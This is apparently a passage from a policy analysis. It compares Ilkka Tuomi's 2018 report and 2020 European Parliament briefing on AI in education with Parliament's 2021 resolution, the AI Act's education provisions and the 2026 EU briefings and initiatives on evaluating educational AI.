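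In 2023 Tuomi revised some of his earlier claims and repeated others. He and his co-authors acknowledged that generative models had regularly surprised their own developers, for example when an image generator could draw "a tapir made of accordion". They wrote only that AI-based assessment "may remain limited" in recognising creative learning. In 2018 Tuomi had thought that asking a deep-learning system why it gave a grade was as futile as asking a clock why it had struck seven. He and his co-authors now wrote that language models can explain what they are doing if asked, though they may invent things. A plausible explanation may still not be the real reason for a grade, so a pupil who appeals needs more than the chatbot's account. But in *Beyond Mastery*, also from 2023, Tuomi brought back the three-level model and again put data-driven AI on the bottom level.

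### What the briefing changed or left out

| Subject | 2018 report | 2020 briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Main technical limit on AI | Access to data | Computing power and energy |
| How neural networks learn | Backpropagation | Hebbian learning, which is the wrong rule |
| Opening up data | Public platforms for data that users contribute | No proposal |
| Teachers' work | Twelve tasks rated for the likely impact of AI | AI systems listed by type of user, without ratings |
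| Exams | Continuous assessment could make high-stakes tests redundant | Continuous assessment appears only as an entry in a table |
| Effects on thinking | Three possible effects | No comparable discussion |
| Bad teaching | A warning that AI can spread it | General advice to transform learning |

Tuomi had already called energy consumption a key bottleneck in footnotes to the 2018 report, so the shift from data to energy was less abrupt than it looks. By 2023, Tuomi and colleagues thought language models could get around the shortage of data by learning from text on the internet. Detailed records of how pupils learn remained fragmented, and the large platform companies held many of them.

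Tuomi's 2018 report proposed public data platforms as a remedy for data monopolies. The proposal built on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. A pupil could request her records from a mathematics app, use software in her browser to remove the identifying details on her own computer, and send the rest to a public platform for training educational AI. Tuomi wanted a pilot first and, if it succeeded, a platform at EU level. The 2020 briefing kept the complaint about data monopolies but dropped this proposal.

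It would have been difficult to carry out because detailed learning data are inherently personal, as Tuomi and colleagues acknowledge, and deleting names may not make the data anonymous. A related idea reappeared in their report as "data spaces", shared arrangements for exchanging data. One association, Prometheus-X, hoped to let its members pool education data for training AI, but the work was still at an early stage.

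Tuomi drew the table of teachers' tasks from an American government database that describes about 1,000 occupations. He took 12 tasks of a middle-school teacher and estimated how much AI might affect each one. He rated five "High": adapting lessons to pupils' needs, keeping records, setting and grading tests, helping pupils who need extra support, and correcting homework. He rated resolving pupils' problems with parents and colleagues "Low" and gave keeping order a question mark. He suggested that the high ratings meant either that AI had become able to do demanding work or that schools had burdened teachers with mechanical tasks.

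The choice of tasks looks reasonable now that chatbots can help with most of the five. But rating tasks one by one hides how they are connected. Tuomi and colleagues point out that marking homework shows a teacher what pupils have misunderstood and how they feel about the work, so a teacher who hands over all the marking may teach less well.

Homework also matters for the idea that continuous assessment could replace exams. Tuomi reasoned that if software follows a pupil's progress almost continuously, a single high-stakes test adds little. But exercises become small exams once they count towards a qualification, and pupils then have less freedom to make mistakes. ChatGPT added a more immediate problem, since a record of daily work is poor evidence if a chatbot may have done it. Tuomi and colleagues cited an anonymous poll at Stanford University in January 2023, in which almost a fifth of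 students said they had used ChatGPT in their final exams. They mentioned proposals to replace some exams with in-person assessment, which would make supervised tests more important again, but they still expected continuous assessment to spread.

The 2018 report's discussion of thinking would have been useful to the committee. Tuomi described three ways AI may affect human abilities. It can support an existing ability, so a person needs less knowledge to do the same job. It can make new abilities possible, as design software lets engineers plan chips that nobody could design by hand. It can also make an ability less important. Speech software, for example, may reduce the disadvantages of dyslexia, but people who rely on machines for arithmetic may find advanced mathematics harder, because it builds on mental arithmetic. Tuomi also said nobody knew whether using AI during sensitive periods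 of childhood could affect the developing brain.

The passage on arithmetic is the closest the briefing comes to the warning about AI taking over the learner's mental work, which Chounta credits to Tuomi. The passage also fits the test results of the Turkish pupils who had practised with a plain chatbot. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* now lists this kind of "cognitive offloading" among the risks AI systems have already shown.

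The briefing's most regrettable omission is the 2018 report's warning that AI could spread bad teaching. Tuomi argued that companies find it easier to sell products that fit current practice than ones that require schools to change, so AI will tend to automate what schools already do. Because software is easy to copy, a poor method can spread quickly. His example was IBM's Watson Classroom, which promised teachers insight into each pupil's learning style, although a large body of research had discredited the concept of learning styles.

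The briefing keeps the advice that AI should help schools transform learning but leaves out the warning. Salazar Gomez and Sarma (2025) repeat that warning in *How to Think of AI in Education* and ask for AI that rests on modernised teaching "instead of amplifying the deficiencies of our legacy system". Members of a committee on education policy had particular reason to hear the warning, because a product can do everything its maker promises and still be built on a bad idea about how children learn.

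## What did the briefing advise Parliament to do, and what came of it?

Tuomi's only direct request to the EU was for the clearing house. The rest of the advice is scattered through the briefing, and some of it is only implied. Parliament's resolution a year later reused some of Tuomi's wording but left out the clearing house, and by December 2026 no EU body was doing that job.

### The clearing house

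In the key findings, Tuomi writes that the EU "needs" a clearing house. He is more cautious in the body of the briefing, where he mentions that member states had many similar initiatives and sees "clear potential for coordinating" them at EU level. That would be a much smaller task than creating a new institution. He doesn't say who would run the clearing house, what it would cost, or how strong the evidence for a product would have to be.

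Tuomi's model was the What Works Clearinghouse in the United States. Its reviewers collect the studies of a product, check whether each study's design can support a causal claim, and publish a rating that a headteacher can use without reading the studies. This takes years, and by 2020 Carnegie Learning was selling MATHia while the clearinghouse's rating was for MATHia's predecessor. A European body would find chatbots even harder to rate, because developers may replace the underlying model within months. It could partly avoid this problem by also rating features, such as withholding the answer until the pupil has tried.

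### Co-design and local capacity

Tuomi blames the lack of evidence partly on differences between classrooms, so a central body could not have solved the whole problem. He calls local knowledge and capacity "critical" and suggests that teachers and developers should design the uses of AI together, but only as "a possible way" to spread good practice. He does not specify what Parliament should do about this, though funding such projects would be the obvious step.

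His first example is New Era of Learning, an EU-funded project in which Finland's largest cities let developers run quick experiments with AI in education and design its uses with teachers and students. His second is the Joint Research Centre's pilot "AI Handbook with and for Teachers", which finished in December 2019. In it, teachers who knew about AI and developers who knew about teaching drew up a prototype for a European network that would write a handbook for schools. Tuomi calls this a "middle-up-down" model, in contrast to developers pushing products onto schools or schools demanding them. He doesn't define the term, but presumably it means that experienced teachers and developers work out good uses, then pass them up to policymakers and down to other classrooms.

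Tuomi reports no effects on learning from either project, and the pilot had produced only a plan for a network. He had also worked on the pilot, for which he wrote an ethics workbook listed in the bibliography. He recommended co-design on weaker evidence than he expected of AI products, though it may still be a good idea.

Tuomi's broadest advice is that AI should help schools change education to suit future needs, but he names no measure that Parliament could take to bring this about. He observes that people usually want AI to ease the strain on existing institutions instead, for example by delivering set course material to each student individually or taking over teachers' repetitive tasks.

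### Four levels of AI skill

Tuomi divides AI skills into four levels (use, modification, development and creation) and asks whether shortages would disappear without government action. At the first level, there had already been progress through "Elements of AI", a free online course by the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor. More than 350,000 people from 170 countries had signed up, and about 40% of the learners were women, more than double the average for computer science courses. At the second level, secondary school students could build a basic chatbot in a few hours with freely available tools. The number of people able to develop new systems was growing very fast, because the field was attractive and graduates in mathematics or physics could adapt their skills fairly easily.

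The difficulty was at the most advanced level, where companies were hiring away the researchers who could create new kinds of model. Tuomi feared that universities would struggle to teach the latest knowledge. He also complained that most estimates of future needs simply extended past trends. This complaint and his doubt that AI-specific training would stay relevant together imply that governments should work out better scenarios before paying for many specialised courses.

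The EU has since decided to teach AI skills more formally. The Commission presented an Education and Skills Package in November 2026 and will pilot an AI Literacy Certificate from the school year 2027/28, according to EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026). Two weeks later, national ministers approved non-binding conclusions on the skills people need to use AI critically and responsibly, according to the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026).

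Whether Tuomi's doubt applies to the certificate depends on what the certificate tests. A pupil who learns one chatbot's menus will soon have to learn new ones. Vasiliki Charisi's *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms: Pedagogical Dimensions* (2026), another briefing for the CULT Committee, uses a wider definition of AI literacy, which includes recognising a system's biases and deciding when not to use it. That kind of judgement should stay useful for longer than knowledge of a particular chatbot's menus.

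### Bias, fairness and privacy

In the part on ethics, Tuomi points out that data-driven AI works by finding biases in its training data, so the question is which biases a society accepts. This question arises, for example, when a program assigns pupils to mathematics classes by ability. Tuomi sorts the unacceptable biases into three groups.

Model bias comes from training. If the data include few recent immigrants, the program's estimates for them will be unreliable, and if teachers used to place able girls too low, the program will learn to do the same. System bias comes from how a school uses the program. A pupil placed in the lower class never sees the harder material, so her results the next year seem to confirm the placement. Social bias comes from existing norms and power structures, and from unequal access to technology. The distinction shows who has to act, since a developer can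 correct the training data but only the school can give the girl harder work.

Tuomi also mentions that AI researchers use more than 24 definitions of fairness. He gives no example, but two of them can conflict. Suppose a program flags pupils who may need help with reading. In each of two schools, it flags 80% of the pupils who need help and 10% of those who don't.

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
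| Pupils | 100 | 100 |
| Pupils who need help | 40 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 32 | 8 |
| False alarms | 6 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 84% | 47% |

The program is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but unfair if it means that a flag should be equally reliable at every school. No developer can achieve both as long as the program raises false alarms and the schools differ in the share of pupils who need help. Tuomi doesn't say who should choose between them. He only observes that fairness in public services rests on a social contract that may not suit private companies. A school that buys commercial grading software has to deal with both that contract and a private company.

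Tuomi briefly mentions a review according to which the GDPR does not adequately address "relational network data", or data about the connections between people. A record of who answers whom in a class forum could help a program form study groups, but each entry concerns at least two pupils, and one may object while the other agrees. Tuomi proposes no amendment. Parliament later declared that companies and schools may process minors' data only with consent or after complete anonymisation. That would make forum records harder to use, because the pattern of replies can identify a pupil even without names. It is also stricter than the GDPR, under which a school can process data it needs for a public task without consent.

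### Parliament's resolution of May 2021

Parliament adopted its resolution in a single vote, by 623 to 12 with 61 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The documents listed as background in the text the committee tabled in April include two papers from the same month and department as Tuomi's briefing, on the cultural and creative sectors and on the audiovisual sector, but not the briefing itself.

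Two of the recitals, the statements that introduce a resolution, nevertheless follow Tuomi's briefing almost word for word. Tuomi named human potential, creativity and "authentic social change" as aims of education, and one recital lists the same three in the same order. The other repeats his point that learning outcomes depend on whether teachers can use technology "in pedagogically meaningful ways". The drafters had almost certainly seen the briefing, or a text that borrowed from it.

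Parliament also changed Tuomi's meaning, though the two texts differ more elsewhere. Tuomi thought data-driven AI systems had an inherent weakness, and he warned that their wide use may limit human development. Parliament warned only against using them "incorrectly", which suggests that careful users have little to fear.

| Subject | Briefing, 2020 | Parliament's text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AI in schools | Transform learning for the future | Make education "as individualised as possible" |
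| Teachers' part in design | Design the uses of AI with teachers | AI programmers should involve teachers "where possible" |
| Guidance for teachers | A European network that writes a handbook | Handbooks and guidelines, kept up to date |
| Specialised AI training | Doubtful that it will stay relevant | Concern that universities offer too little of it |
| Checks on products | A clearing house for evidence | Regular independent audits against set criteria |

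An audit of the kind Parliament wanted would show whether a product follows the rules, but not necessarily whether pupils learn more with it.

Some other similarities are misleading. Parliament warned that AI could scale up "bad pedagogical practices", as Tuomi had in his 2018 report but not in the briefing. The sentence comes from an amendment that the Internal Market Committee was considering on 15 April 2020, before the briefing came out. The same batch of amendments dealt with a proposal to classify AI in education as high-risk, so that idea didn't come from the briefing either. Parliament also expected AI to help teachers understand their students' "learning methods and styles", although in 2018 Tuomi had given learning styles as his example of a discredited idea that AI might spread.

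### What the AI Act requires

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, two days after the committee tabled its report. The proposal already treated some educational AI as high-risk, so the resolution cannot have caused that classification. The Act became law in 2024. Education policy is mainly the responsibility of the member states, and the EU can only support it, but the Act binds companies and schools because it regulates products on the European market.

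Chounta quotes the four educational uses that the Act classes as high-risk:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

Essay scoring that counts towards a grade clearly belongs here. Chounta thinks it is unclear whether intelligent tutoring systems do. A program that uses a pupil's wrong answer to 1/2 plus 1/3 to choose the next exercise is literally evaluating an outcome and steering learning. But it would be odd to regulate it as strictly as a program that decides who gets into university.

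The Act requires documentation for high-risk systems and an assessment that they meet the legal requirements. Schools that use these systems also have duties, though few have the legal staff to handle them. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education.

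The Act goes further on emotions. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Tuomi had listed "student attention and emotion detection" among the systems that support teachers, without comment. A camera program that shows a teacher which pupils look bored is now illegal in the EU. The ban doesn't cover software that detects when a pupil has spent ten minutes on one exercise, because it doesn't use biometric data.

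### Two briefings for the same committee in 2026

In March 2026 the CULT Committee received new briefings on AI in classrooms. Chounta wrote about thinking and Charisi about teaching methods. Both want teachers to decide how to use AI in lessons and worry that pupils will let AI do their thinking. They differ most in what they ask the EU to do.

Chounta wants products to meet certain conditions before schools use them. High-risk systems would need a "cognitive impact assessment" to check, for example, whether a program makes pupils dependent on it and whether it suits their age. Chounta also proposes that public institutions evaluate a system's teaching value before buying it, and that companies publish the evidence for their claims in a register. A quality label would show which products meet a minimum standard.

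Charisi prefers regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities, developers and schools test a system under supervision and judge whether it is safe and educationally sound. Sandboxes are closer to the co-design that Tuomi recommended, and they let authorities respond to problems that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But a sandbox covers only the products that enter it, and Charisi doesn't say how an ordinary school should evaluate a tool before adopting it. Chounta's plan covers that better, but it would cost small companies more. The EU could adopt both approaches.

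Charisi cites the 2021 resolution but does not discuss Tuomi. Chounta calls his briefing "foundational" and credits it with a warning about AI taking over mental work, but the briefing contains no such warning. Chounta does not mention the clearing house, although it is the part of the briefing closest to the proposed register. Companies would present their own evidence in the register, so Carnegie Learning could enter a flattering account of the RAND trial. A clearing house would have independent reviewers check that account, as the American one did.

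### Who judges the evidence now?

The American model, the What Works Clearinghouse, has lost much of its support. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many research contracts of the Institute of Education Sciences, which runs the clearinghouse, and a month later it dismissed most of the institute's staff. The clearinghouse still seems to be operating, since it reviewed the RAND algebra trial in 2026. But a European version would need more secure funding than one government's annual budget.

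In the EU, several bodies each do part of the work. The European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) presents a review of research on generative AI, in which the reviewers conclude that educational tools generally produce better learning than general-purpose ones. This helps a ministry decide what kind of product to favour, but a teacher choosing between two mathematics apps needs an evaluation of each.

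In 2026 the EU's education agency, EACEA, published *Advancing digital education for every learner*, a collection of promising practices. Agency staff used fixed criteria to choose two from each of the 27 member states. Equal quotas make for a good showcase, but a body that ranked products by evidence could not use them.

The Commission has also updated its 2022 ethical guidelines for teachers, and the 2026 edition is the closest thing to the handbook that Tuomi and Parliament wanted. According to Charisi, the Commission's guidance stresses human oversight, transparency, and digital and media literacy. Teachers can use it to ask better questions about a product, but they still have to find the evidence themselves.

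On 20 November 2026 the European Commission and eight member states launched a consortium for shared digital services in education, hosted by the Netherlands. The Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education* lists the consortium's tasks, which include cloud infrastructure, AI for education, secure data exchange and support for European companies, but not judging whether products work. The consortium is somewhat closer to the public data platforms that Tuomi proposed in 2018 and later dropped.

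His advice on local capacity has fared better. From 2027 a new EU network will connect national and regional services that advise schools on subjects including digital technology and AI, EUbusiness reports, and the Erasmus+ programme will help fund 30 regional services. These advisers could do much of what Tuomi wanted from a clearing house if someone gave them independent reviews. The package also proposes two recommendations to member states, one on basic skills and one on the teaching profession. The second stresses teachers' say in how schools use AI. Both were still awaiting Council approval on 5 November, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026).

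The Commission had separately planned a roadmap for digital education up to 2030. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a broader plan, "Quality Education for All: A 2040 Roadmap". The European Commission's *Commission launches Call for Evidence on new Education Package* (2026) doesn't mention the earlier roadmap, so the Commission may have merged it into the new plan.
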